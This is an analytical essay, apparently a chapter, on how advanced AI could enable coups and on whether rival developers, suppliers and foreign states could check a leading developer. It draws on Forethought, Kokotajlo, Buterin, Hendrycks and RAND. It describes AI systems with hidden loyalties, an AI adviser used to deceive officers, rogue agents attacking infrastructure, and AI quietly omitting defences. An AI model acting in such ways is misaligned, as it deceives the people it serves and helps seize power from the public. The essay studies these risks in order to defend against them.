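*AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways in which AI could make it easier to seize power. It assumes AI far more capable than the systems of the time, surpassing the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. Each of the three ways would remove a different part of what saved the Assembly in Seoul.

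An AI workforce loyal to one leader would remove the check that comes from people refusing orders. Forethought observes that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, which gives many people a little power over what a leader can do. AI systems trained to obey would not stall over a flight plan or wait behind a bridge. They also would not need to guess which side was winning, so Singh's coordination problem would disappear for every post they filled. A plotter would not have to replace a whole army with AI, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces did not intervene.

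Forethought thinks a government could end up with robot soldiers that obey one man, even if nobody was planning a coup. For example, a military might buy robots during a confrontation with a rival power and require them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling what they should do when the two conflict. If a president later gave an illegal order, the robots might obey it. Writing a better rule is difficult, because in a constitutional crisis the courts, the legislature and the president may each claim to have the law on their side.

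A loyal AI workforce would also weaken strikes. If AI systems can run the ministries and power stations, a ruler can wait while the staff stay at home. Forethought compares the effect on public finances to that of oil, which lets some governments fund themselves without taxing their citizens and so reduces their need to please them. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies could ignore a tax revolt. This would undermine the mechanism that Chenoweth and Stephan consider decisive, because the ruler would no longer need the protesters' work or taxes.

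The second danger is an AI system with a *hidden loyalty*, meaning it appears to serve the institution that uses it but really serves someone else. This would keep others from noticing the plot. The army in Seoul at least knew who had given its orders, but an army that relied on such systems might not learn whom they served until the day of the coup. A hidden loyalty could also defeat De Bruin's counterweights, since a presidential guard cannot protect anybody with equipment the plotters secretly control.

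Forethought considered it very difficult in 2025 to put a hidden loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing, because the work needed many technical staff and the resulting deception was crude. It expects this to change if AI takes over AI research and few humans still watch how developers build new systems. It acknowledges that detection methods will improve too, but worries that auditors will have weaker AI than the firm they are auditing, or too little access to its systems.

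The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is to leak. Suppose each accomplice has a 2 per cent chance of warning somebody in time. If a plot needs 100 people, the chance that at least one will do so is about 87 per cent. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. In Debs and Monteiro's model, opponents can usually deter a riser who needs 100 accomplices but will usually miss one who needs five. The true figure for five is probably even lower, because real accomplices don't decide independently and a leader picks the people he trusts most.

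The third danger is that a few people have *exclusive access* to systems far stronger than anyone else's. Opponents could still notice, refuse and organise, but they would probably lose. The insiders could plan for each move a court or a general might make, with better advice than either has. They might also be able to conceal how capable their systems are, depending on what a developer has to disclose. An executive could get such access by ordinary means, such as insisting that monitoring slows him down or creates legal risk.

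Exclusive access could also help insiders to "make a fact" in Singh's sense. Forethought imagines an army that still has human soldiers but whose officers mostly consult the same AI adviser. A few plotters gain control of the adviser and use it to tell every officer at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This would be far more persuasive than a radio broadcast, because each officer would hear it privately from a source he relies on every day. Officers might still discover the lie if they telephoned each other before acting on it.

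A president could benefit from all this without robot soldiers. Governments have many legal powers they hardly use because they lack the staff. With enough AI labour, a leader could investigate every opponent's taxes and building permits while leaving supporters alone. No single day would resemble 3 December in Seoul, so there would be no obvious moment for a crowd to gather or a legislature to vote.

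### A break-up that comes too late

Forethought gives one scenario in which a government does act against a company. The company's AI systems take over its research, then its other office work, and then physical tasks, until they have replaced all its employees. The company produces years' worth of inventions in months, takes in trillions of dollars in revenue and investment, and builds huge numbers of factories and general-purpose robots. The government, worried about monopoly power, tries to break the company up. The chief executive orders the robots to make an army of small drones, uses it against the country's military and political leaders, and declares himself acting head of state.

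In this scenario, officials notice the company's growth, see a problem and agree on a remedy, so three of the five conditions for balancing hold at least in part. But the officials act too late, and they bring an antitrust case on the wrong assumption that the company will obey the judge, as Standard Oil did in 1911. The company no longer needs the banks, staff and courts that made Standard Oil comply, and its chief executive learns from the lawsuit that he has to use his advantage soon or lose it.

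The scenario is hardly a forecast, and it leaves out the people who would have to approve the factories, connect them to the grid and sell them the machinery. The company's suppliers, insurers and investors would see large numbers of robots leaving the production line. A government that had followed the company's growth would have had many chances to inspect the factories or limit what they could make, long before it filed a lawsuit. The scenario is therefore stronger evidence that a break-up is a poor emergency measure than that a government would have no other options.

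### What insiders would still need

Insiders with the best AI still need data centres to run it. The chips come mostly from factories in Taiwan, which depend on machines from the Netherlands. A large data centre has a fixed location and uses as much electricity as a city. If the power company, the police or the army cut the power, the AI workforce inside would stop, unless copies were running elsewhere. The home government could cut the power within hours if it knew it had to and its officials carried out the order.

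Physical force is harder to obtain than computing power. Forethought accepts that building an army is currently slow, and that anyone who tried it privately would attract attention long before the army was strong enough to matter. The report also says that robots able to match human workers at every task would require significant technological progress. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. The factories would still have to be built first.

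Of the report's four routes to a coup with military AI, only a secret build-up of forces works without the state's help. The others (a flawed chain of command, hidden loyalties in military systems, and hacking) require the armed forces to have already deployed autonomous weapons widely. Governments therefore control much of this danger through what they choose to buy. As long as human soldiers do most of the fighting, insiders, like any other plotters, must persuade enough of them or keep them in their barracks.

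Forethought argues that these obstacles could fall quickly and at the same time. Competition between armies would push governments to automate, and AI that sped up research and manufacturing would make things faster to build. That could happen, but software can improve within weeks, while a factory takes longer because it needs concrete, machine tools and a grid connection even if AI designs it perfectly. The best chance to stop insiders may come during the years when they have extraordinary software but still depend on other people's electricity and soldiers.

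The report's most hopeful scenario is one in which several independent organisations have strong AI. If everyone had access to such systems, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could use theirs to resist. Developers with similar capabilities could check each other's systems for hidden loyalties and monitor each other's AI in sensitive posts. Forethought recommends that armies buy from several suppliers, that no one person command enough autonomous weapons for a coup, and that the weapons have an off switch that doesn't depend on the AI behaving well. AI systems could also be trained to refuse illegal orders and report them, which would partly make up for the loss of people who might have refused.

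This resembles De Bruin's counterbalancing, with AI systems in place of presidential guards, and it may have similar drawbacks. Rival systems under separate command could stop a coup from succeeding, but they could also turn a failed coup into a war between AI systems, which might lack the reluctance to fire on colleagues that has kept most human coups short.

Independence also takes more than having several suppliers. Three arms manufacturers that design their weapons with the same developer's AI could all pass on the same hidden loyalty, so Forethought wants them to use AI from different developers. This safeguard works only while other developers stay close enough to the leader to understand what its systems are doing, and a government can remove it by merging the leading projects into one. Officials might do so for good reasons, such as protecting AI models from foreign spies, but they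 would then depend on a single project for their weapons, their advice and any warning of problems with either.

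## Whether rival developers could catch or contain a leader

Rival developers work on the same problems as the leader, with much the same tools. They could limit its insiders' power by catching up, so that no developer's systems were far better than the others'. They could also try to contain the leader, for instance by sharing discoveries with each other but not with the leader.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) doubted that rivals could reliably catch or contain a leader. He accepted Christiano's expectation that AI would change the world like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, with progress spread over many projects, but he still saw at least a 30 per cent chance that one project would become able to take over the world. In his model, each project can publish a discovery or hoard it. The leader can use everything others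 publish as well as its own hoard, so it has more to work with than any single rival, even though the rest of the world discovers far more in total.

### Trade as a coalition

Kokotajlo's essay argued that rivals would struggle to combine their research against such a leader, because AI progress depends heavily on a few exceptional people talking face to face. In the comments, Christiano objected that a coalition would look much like the existing world economy, where firms already pay to use each other's private innovations. He argued that a project that refuses to sell its innovations falls behind competitors that sell theirs, because it has less money for computing power, energy and data, which he thought mattered more to AI progress than rare insights.

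Kokotajlo answered that a coalition would have to keep its discoveries from the leader, which is very hard. One firm can keep trade secrets from the rest of the economy, but a group that makes up much of the economy will include somebody who leaks or sells its secrets. The group could entrust them to a few chief executives and boards, but then everyone else would have a second set of insiders to worry about. It could also cut the leader off from the world's technology, but anyone powerful enough to do that could shut the leader down instead.

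He added that the second to tenth projects could beat the leader if they united, and so could the second to tenth most powerful states, but states don't normally unite this way. He expected two or three blocs of similar strength. That would be a fairly good result for anyone worried about insiders, since no bloc could ignore the others.

Christiano also thought that a leader whose technology really was that productive could dominate the world just by selling products. Kokotajlo doubted this, because such a firm would attract attention and somebody would nationalise, tax or copy it. Christiano had made much the same point about confiscation five years earlier.

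Kokotajlo first suggested that patient investors could solve the problem of revenue. DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year, and a leader might need only a few years of such support. Wei Dai, another participant, objected that in an economy growing that fast, AI research would absorb perhaps a tenth of all output, and no company could pay for it without profits. Kokotajlo largely accepted this, because investors who could afford the leading project one year would be comparatively poor the next.

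Dai had a better answer, which he calls the "search engine" model in *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas*. A company can sell AI services without giving away the technology behind them, as Google does with search. Most leading American developers now do this by keeping their models on their own computers and charging customers to send requests. Christiano's objection is therefore much weaker against today's developers than against one that depends on investors' money. A developer that keeps its strongest model to itself gives up some revenue, but it can offset the loss by selling weaker ones.

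A government could also get around the problem by taxing the whole AI economy and spending the proceeds on one secret project, whose budget would grow as fast as that economy. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily. He didn't think a company could, because it would already need a large share of the world's spending to have more computing power than everyone else combined.

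In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo suggests that he and Christiano had been talking past each other. He was imagining a corporation that takes over the US government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", rather than one that fights it. A takeover of this kind is much closer to what insiders might try. Trade may keep rival firms rich and well equipped, but it does not protect government ministries from such a takeover.

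### Thirty years in three

Kokotajlo bases his timescale on military history. He thinks that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years before. His example is the Germany of 1939 transported to 1910. If progress becomes 10 times faster, a 3-year lead should give the same advantage as a 30-year lead did then. If it becomes 100 times faster, a lead of less than four months should be enough.

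One reader replied that the German army would have run out of fuel, because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied it. He also pointed to Afghanistan, where American invaders faced weapons left over from a war that ended in 1989, and the United States still suffered a political defeat. Another reader objected that the 30 years apply to a country that is already large. A project that spends a billion dollars a year, about 1/100,000 of the world economy, would first have to double in size about seventeen times. Kokotajlo answered that Cortés started at least as small.

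Kokotajlo later found a worse mistake himself. He explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a rival makes 12 discoveries a year and the leader has kept 36 secret, so the rival needs three years to catch up. If progress becomes ten times faster, the rival makes 120 a year and needs less than four months. Kokotajlo thinks a three-year lead at the faster pace would be enough for world domination, but the leader would need 360 secret discoveries to have one.

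The leader keeps its three-year lead only if every project keeps all its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo compares this to two cars that join a motorway three seconds apart and stay three seconds apart as they accelerate. If nine tenths of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which helps its rivals equally, its lead shrinks dramatically. This makes it easier for rivals to catch a developer that depends on outside research. It helps them much less against a developer whose AI workforce makes most of its discoveries in secret, which is the situation people fear most.

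Faster progress also leaves opponents less time to respond. If they have eighteen months to act, and need seven to notice the threat and agree on a response and another six to carry it out, they can finish in time. If progress becomes ten times faster, the eighteen months shrink to 1.8. AI might cut the time needed to carry out the response from six months to 0.6, but if people and committees still take seven months to notice and agree, opponents will be 5.8 months late.

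Rival developers have an advantage over other outsiders because they would be building better systems anyway. They don't have to suspect the leader or agree with anyone before they start, so competition can narrow a lead that no regulator knows about. But an equally good model is not enough to stop the insiders. A rival still has to learn what they are doing before it can use its model against them, and it is no better at finding out than other outsiders are.

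### Defence with the second-best AI

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks people could do a great deal to defend themselves with AI slightly worse than the leader's. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) replies to a scenario by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which an AI system that has escaped human control uses biological weapons to kill almost everyone in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI there gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn the world's fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors and air filters in buildings.

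He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. The defences would not have to be perfect. A high chance that an attack would partly fail could deter attackers who already hold powerful positions and have a good deal to lose, such as the executives of a successful company.

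Buterin also expects defenders to win in computer security eventually, because programmers with good AI can find the flaws in their software before they release it. He concedes that, in the short term, an attacker who alone had such an AI would find many flaws. His argument also depends on police and security forces that the leader does not control, on defences the leader cannot hack all at once, and on people who still want to protect themselves. He concludes that defence is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead, so he wants AI capabilities to spread and distrusts plans to help one well-meaning laboratory win.

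Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a well-prepared rival could foil any particular attack. But he expects the leading companies to have merged by then, and fears that a rival six months behind would lose. He would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the leader. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's coup report, replied that a six-month delay seems fine, since both physical infrastructure and an AI takeover would take years. His reply is convincing for attacks that need factories or robots, but less so for hacking and persuasion, where software can do most of the damage before any are built.

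The AI researcher Abram Demski raised a different problem in the same discussion. The defences would have to come from the best AI systems, which all work together in the scenario, and those systems could fail to produce the defences that mattered or produce poor ones. Human insiders could do the same if their firm supplied the tools that everyone else used for protection. If a bank's software had 100 flaws and the insiders had their AI report only 95, the bank would be much safer from ordinary criminals but still vulnerable to the insiders.

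A second developer's AI would help, though perhaps less than hoped. If it has a 70 per cent chance of finding each of the five remaining flaws, it has only a 17 per cent chance of finding all five, and an attacker may need just one. Davidson suggested that human experts also list promising defences themselves and treat any that the AI missed as a warning. Kokotajlo doubted that this would settle anything, because experts disagree about priorities and a missing defence would be weak evidence of bad intent.

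### How long a lead has lasted

Kokotajlo hopes that several companies will stay within three months of each other. Data on released models show how long past leads have lasted. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, published by The Decoder, reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

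A lead measured in time should shrink as progress speeds up. Epoch AI finds that progress on the index became about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, which alone would have cut a one-year lead to a little over six months. The longest lead since then was about half that, so stronger competition or more frequent releases probably explain the rest of the decline.

The seven-week figure is a misleading guide to how long insiders might have, because it counts every model as a separate leader. The table shows the models that took the lead on Epoch's scores from November 2025 onward, and the one that matched them in June 2026.

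| Release | Model | Developer | Score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.4 | 150.9–160.4 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.7 | 152.2–161.4 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 | 153.8–164.1 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.9 | 155.4–165.5 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 |
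| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 161.0 | 158.2–169.2 |

OpenAI overtook its own best model three times and stayed on top for about six months. Insiders keep their access when their firm replaces one model with a better one, so the six months are more relevant to them than the seven weeks.

Nobody can say exactly when, or whether, OpenAI's lead ended. ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that Epoch AI had ranked Claude Fable 5 one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, but the scores in the table put it slightly behind. Epoch AI finds that the best score rises by about 14 points a year, so one point represents less than four weeks of progress. The uncertainty ranges are also far wider than one point.

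When GPT-5.5 Pro came out, it was five points ahead of Anthropic's best released model, Claude Opus 4.7, a lead of about four months at the usual rate of progress. Anthropic closed the gap in 47 days. The most likely explanation is that it already had a better model in development, so the real gap between the two companies was less than four months.

The competition remained close afterwards. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second on a different index, with Meta third among the developers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* then claimed a lead of 5.5 points over Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at a twentieth of the cost. These are OpenAI's own comparisons, so they are better evidence that the two firms are close than that OpenAI is ahead.

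Developers outside the small leading group are further behind. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Models that anyone can download and run have a similar lag. One of the best, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, scored close to Gemini 3 Pro from seven months earlier. A government or newspaper that no leading developer would serve could therefore still use AI only about seven months behind the best. Whether that is good enough depends on how fast the leader's AI is improving.

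All these figures describe models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI lists an unreleased Google DeepMind system called AI Co-Mathematician, for example, but has no score for it. Two firms that release equally good models on the same day are level on the index, even if one has been using its model internally for eight months and the other for two, so that the first had the capability six months earlier. The index is therefore good evidence about a developer that grows openly, but it can hardly show how far ahead a developer is with a model it keeps to itself.

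### Claude Mythos Preview

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too dangerous to release publicly. The model could find and exploit software flaws by itself, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks. Yet Anthropic did not reach the top of Epoch's index until it released Claude Fable 5 in June. Ranking developers by their released models that April would have put OpenAI first and missed Mythos Preview.

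Anthropic disclosed the model's existence, whereas insiders planning to misuse a model would keep it secret. It limited access to its own staff and a few customers, and later to partners in Project Glasswing, who could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in important software. The partners included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic expected that defending the world's infrastructure might take years, while AI capabilities would advance substantially within months.

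Google competes directly with Anthropic, and both Google and Amazon rent it computing power. The companies that received the model therefore included some of those best able to restrain Anthropic. Access probably made them safer, because nobody, including people at Anthropic, could use the flaws they repaired against them. A firm that wanted to dominate its partners would be unlikely to help them repair those flaws. The partners could also test the model themselves, so they did not have to wait for a leak to learn what it could do, but they could not have learned from testing how Anthropic's own staff were using it.

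Sharing also gave the partners a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, whether or not anyone intended this. A bank that expects early access to the next model, and fears its competitors getting it first, is unlikely to lead a campaign against Anthropic. Companies and governments outside the project had less information and weaker protection, so they had more reason to object but less ability to do so. Anthropic alone decided which companies and governments were important enough to include, without any publicly agreed criteria.

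At least one rival seems to have reached a comparable level within about half a year. CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades* reports that both new models meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety rules. OpenAI made that assessment itself, by its own standard, so it does not show that the models match Mythos Preview. It also does not show when OpenAI first had such a model privately, which may have been months before the launch. If half a year is roughly right, Anthropic's lead was too short for defenders to finish repairing the world's software, but possibly long enough for insiders to break into a good deal of it.

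### Suppliers who refuse

A leader also depends on other companies for chips, computing power and sometimes models, and they could refuse to supply it. Google is well placed to refuse, since it sells cloud computing and develops competing models. However, CoinGape reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership in which Google Cloud would sell OpenAI's models to business customers. Google evidently expected to gain more from a share of its rival's sales than from keeping OpenAI's models off its cloud.

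Refusing to sell chips to the leader works slowly, because the leader keeps the chips it already has. If the leader has twice as much computing power as its nearest rival, and the rival doubles its own every year, the rival catches up a year after the leader's supply stops. In the meantime, the leader can use its existing chips however it likes, and may do so with more urgency.

Cloud companies could act much faster, because they can disconnect the leader's rented computers within hours. But this would also cut off the leader's customers, which might include hospitals and government departments, and a leader that expected trouble could build its own data centres. Refusing to sell the leader AI models would achieve the least, because it already has its own, although the same refusal could ruin a company that builds its products on somebody else's AI.

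Each supplier also has an incentive to let the others refuse. If three cloud companies each provide a third of the leader's computing power and one withdraws, the other two can take over its business. The company that withdrew then loses a large customer and barely slows the leader down. All three could withdraw together, but competitors who agree to boycott a customer may break antitrust law. A government could solve both problems by ordering all three to stop supplying the leader, though it would first need a reason to do so.

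Suppliers are unlikely to discover on their own that insiders at a developer are misusing its models. A cloud company can see how much computing power a customer uses, but usually not what for. A few insiders misusing an existing model may need no extra chips, and their requests could easily go unnoticed among those of thousands of colleagues. A cloud company that received a credible warning could cut them off faster than any court could, but the warning would have to come from someone who worked at the developer or had tested the model.

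## Whether foreign states would act in time

Foreign states have spies and armed forces, and American courts can't forbid them to use either. They could try to stop a developer that its competitors can't catch up with or contain. The best-known argument that they would is in *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who expect states to threaten to disable any project that bids for dominance in AI, and so to deter one another from trying.

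### The threat to disable a project

The three are an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and a founder of the data company Scale AI. They are concerned about *superintelligence*, by which they mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the United States rushed to build it first, it could either lose control of the system, which would endanger every country, or keep control and be able to dictate terms to every other country. China and Russia would lose either way, so they would have good reason to disable the project while they still could, and an American government that expected this would have good reason not to begin.

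Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers in the Cold War. They think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because a large data centre is easy to find and extremely hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars. They prefer the standoff to a voluntary pause, which they expect states to break unless somebody threatens force.

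Deterrence of this kind needs only one alarmed state to take preventive action, so it avoids the quarrels that ruined many ancient coalitions. But it also lets the most nervous government decide for everyone. Suppose three rivals each have a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a bid for dominance and attacking it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one attacks is about 27 per cent.

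Rivals could also make the opposite mistake and leave the job to each other. China might hope that Russia will take the risk, and Russia that China will. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis of the proposal and its critics, suggests that Russia may have more reason to attack because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

### What the threat requires

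The threat deters a state only if its rivals know how far the project has got, recognise when it becomes intolerable, and convince the state that they will act. They must also believe the state won't retaliate too severely.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to learn about AI projects mostly through their intelligence services. They add that a state able to disable a project could use that threat to demand inspections. AI systems might carry out the inspections on site, examining the developer's code and reporting only whether the developer was keeping to agreed limits, so that no trade secrets leaked.

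Delaney agrees that China will probably follow American work closely. But he notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI model can lead to superintelligence, so Beijing could receive accurate reports and still not see a threat. American officials misjudged the Soviet bomb programme in much the same way.

Delaney points out that people who want deterrence that relies on spying to work might prefer developers not to adopt the strongest protection against hackers, so that rivals can see what the developers are doing. Weaker protection would also make it easier for thieves, or the insiders themselves, to copy a model unnoticed.

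The threshold for acting is harder to recognise than in nuclear deterrence. Everyone knows when a nuclear strike has happened, whereas AI systems improve gradually, and the leader can expand its work slowly enough that no single step seems worth a war. A government that would certainly react if its rival's computing power jumped by 80 per cent overnight might not react to growth of 5 per cent a month, which produces about the same increase in a year.

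Delaney reports one reply, that an unclear line can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, so it is more cautious. Rivals can also show their limits by starting with minor sabotage and increasing the pressure. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to set out in advance the steps from spying through covert and open sabotage to military attack, so that nobody mistakes one step for another.

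These replies are persuasive if progress is slow. But rivals who reveal their limits in stages need time for each stage. If rivals go through four rounds of sabotage, protest and negotiation at two months each, they need eight months to make their limits clear, which is too long if the project needs only six.

China might also decide not to attack because it hopes to catch up. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A follower with that belief has good reason to wait, and may give up hope only when it is too late to act. Delaney answers that China has so much less computing power that it might fall behind even with stolen copies of the best American models. That gives China a motive for sabotage, but only if its leaders accept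 that they are losing.

Delaney also considers military strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects far outside the accepted rules of international conduct, though he adds that such rules can change quickly. They may already be changing. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But Iran was already in conflict with the United States, and attacking a nuclear power's own territory in peacetime would be a much bigger step.

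Fear of retaliation is probably the best reason to doubt the threat. The United States might respond fiercely to an attack on its soil, especially if it had publicly promised to. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to limit the damage by having states build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify these sites. They compare such an agreement to the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable. These measures would make a war less likely to spread, but an attack mild enough for the United States to forgive may still be too mild to stop the project.

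### How likely states are to act

Delaney reduces the argument to three claims about the United States and China. He gives his own estimate for each, assuming the claims above it in the table are true.

| Claim | Estimate | Main reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% | Nuclear weapons might still protect China, and its leaders may find the idea too speculative |
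| China's attacks delay American AI development by at least six months | 60% | China may fear escalation, or expect to catch up |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | It might think China is bluffing, or manage to continue despite the attacks |

These estimates multiply to about 25 per cent, which Delaney presents as the chance that the whole dynamic slows AI development by six months or more. But his second claim already requires a delay of that length, so his estimates imply a 42 per cent chance of the delay and a 25 per cent chance that both the delay happens and the United States then gives way. The higher figure may be more relevant to insiders, because a six-month delay could give other opponents time to act whatever the United States decides. Both figures rest on one researcher's judgement about events without a close precedent.

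In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the variables that shape the pressure for preventive war and apply them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match or exceed humans. The paper offers this framework without making a forecast. It was first a working paper, and RAND, an American research organisation, later published a version. Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves, as well as to deny them to a rival, so the leading country could be the one that attacks.

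The pressure depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. The newsletter Import AI says the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It adds that this puts government advisers in a difficult position, because explaining how much AI could change the balance of power may also give a government a reason to attack. Similarly, in Debs and Monteiro's model, a state tolerates an opponent's rise when the expected effect is small.

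At least in public, the belief seems stronger in the country that is ahead. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that in November 2026 President Trump said the United States was leading, China was second, and "Whoever wins SI wins". SI, short for "super intelligence", is his administration's preferred term for AI. If Chinese leaders believe him, they have more reason to attack than their own experts have given them, but if they think he is exaggerating, they will probably wait.

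Other RAND researchers would rather reduce the temptation to attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes restraint on both sides, mutual assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand whatever rivals do with advanced AI, rather than try to win the race or slow it. A state does not have to attack to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead if any lead is unlikely to be decisive.

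One clear advantage of resilience is that it works against insiders nobody has detected. A power grid that can survive an attack by a hostile AI system can also survive one directed by someone nobody suspects. But preparations against a foreign army would do little to protect a government whose own advisers and software suppliers had turned against it.

### What players do in exercises

RAND studies how governments might behave in such a crisis through its Day After AGI exercises, in which players take the roles of the senior officials who advise the president on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players work out what a crisis means for the United States, discuss options from their staffs and recommend what the president should do. According to RAND's Rich Girven, RAND ran the exercises 52 times in about a year, using nine scenarios. Policymakers, researchers,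 technologists and industry leaders played for a combined total of more than 1,400 hours. Each session lasts two hours, so the average run had about 13 players.

Each of RAND's scenarios combines an acute crisis for American security or the economy with a sign of where AI may be heading, according to *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a report on the Two Moonshots scenario. In another scenario, Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times, rogue AI agents carry out a worldwide cyberattack and the players must decide how the United States should respond.

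According to RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on Robot Insurgency, players favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed the attack on China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. A response suited to one culprit could therefore be useless or dangerous if another was responsible. If insiders had secretly caused the damage, officials would also have to consider executives at an American company as suspects, some of whom they might be asking for technical advice.

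This result matters for sabotage as a deterrent. A state whose training run fails may not know whether a rival, a disgruntled employee or an ordinary fault caused the failure. That uncertainty makes covert sabotage attractive, but it also makes it a poor deterrent, because a government that doesn't know it was punished won't learn to stop.

The exercises show how players reason, but they cannot be used to estimate how likely a real government is to act. If players recommended military action in three runs out of four, that would not mean a real government had a 75 per cent chance of taking it. Players know that nobody will die, they have two hours instead of weeks, and the organisers choose the crisis. The exercises also begin once something has visibly gone wrong, so they cannot measure how long a government would take to notice that insiders were secretly gaining power.

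### What weaker states can do

Most governments could not credibly threaten an American or Chinese project. *Middle powers*, meaning states with some influence but little chance of leading in AI, have to find another way to protect themselves.

A middle power could ally with a superpower and hope that it wins the race to superintelligence. Some researchers who modelled the geopolitics of AI in 2025 call this the "Vassal's Wager". It succeeds only if the superpower builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a ruinous war. For illustration, if each of these had a 60 per cent chance given the ones before it, the wager would succeed about 22 per cent of the time. Even then, the middle power could do nothing if the superpower later broke its promises or violated the middle power's sovereignty.

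By Kaufman and colleagues' definition, a middle power that makes the Vassal's Wager is bandwagoning, even if it joins the United States out of fear of China, because it is helping a state that could come to dominate the whole system. It is also assuming that the government of its patron controls that country's AI. If insiders had taken over that government, the middle power would depend on them instead.

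In a companion plan, called balancing, the middle powers would form a coalition to limit the superpowers. They could, for example, withhold the Dutch machines that chip factories depend on. But this would work at least as slowly as a refusal to sell chips, and each member would have a reason to make a separate deal.

The policy writer Anton Leicht objects that Washington would not yield. Remarks Trump made in Shenzhen in November 2026 give this objection some support. He said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Middle powers may also be reluctant to defy Washington. In one informal war game, even China's economic partners, such as Brazil, would not support its counterproposal to an American deal on AI because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

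Still, this objection is weaker against a coalition with modest aims than against one that wants to stop American AI development. A president who would never agree to halt the country's leading firms might accept inspections of them rather than lose access to essential machines. He might even welcome the inspections if he also feared the insiders.

Forethought's Tom Davidson suggests that middle powers should trade their support for guarantees. A country might supply chipmaking equipment or political backing in return for permanent access to the best models and a place among the inspectors. This is mostly bandwagoning, since the country helps the leader and shares in its gains. A guarantee is balancing only to the extent that it limits what the leader can do.

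Fearon's commitment problem is that the leader may break its promises to middle powers once it no longer needs their support. They should therefore ask for things it cannot easily take back, such as hosting some of the data centres that run the best models. But Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres overseas, Global Times reports.

Delaney, with China in mind, mentions that the United States could build a rule into its AI models that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to create a new AI without that rule. He doubts the United States would accept such a strict limit. If the rule also covered the American government, it would protect Americans from insiders too, provided the insiders had not trained the models.

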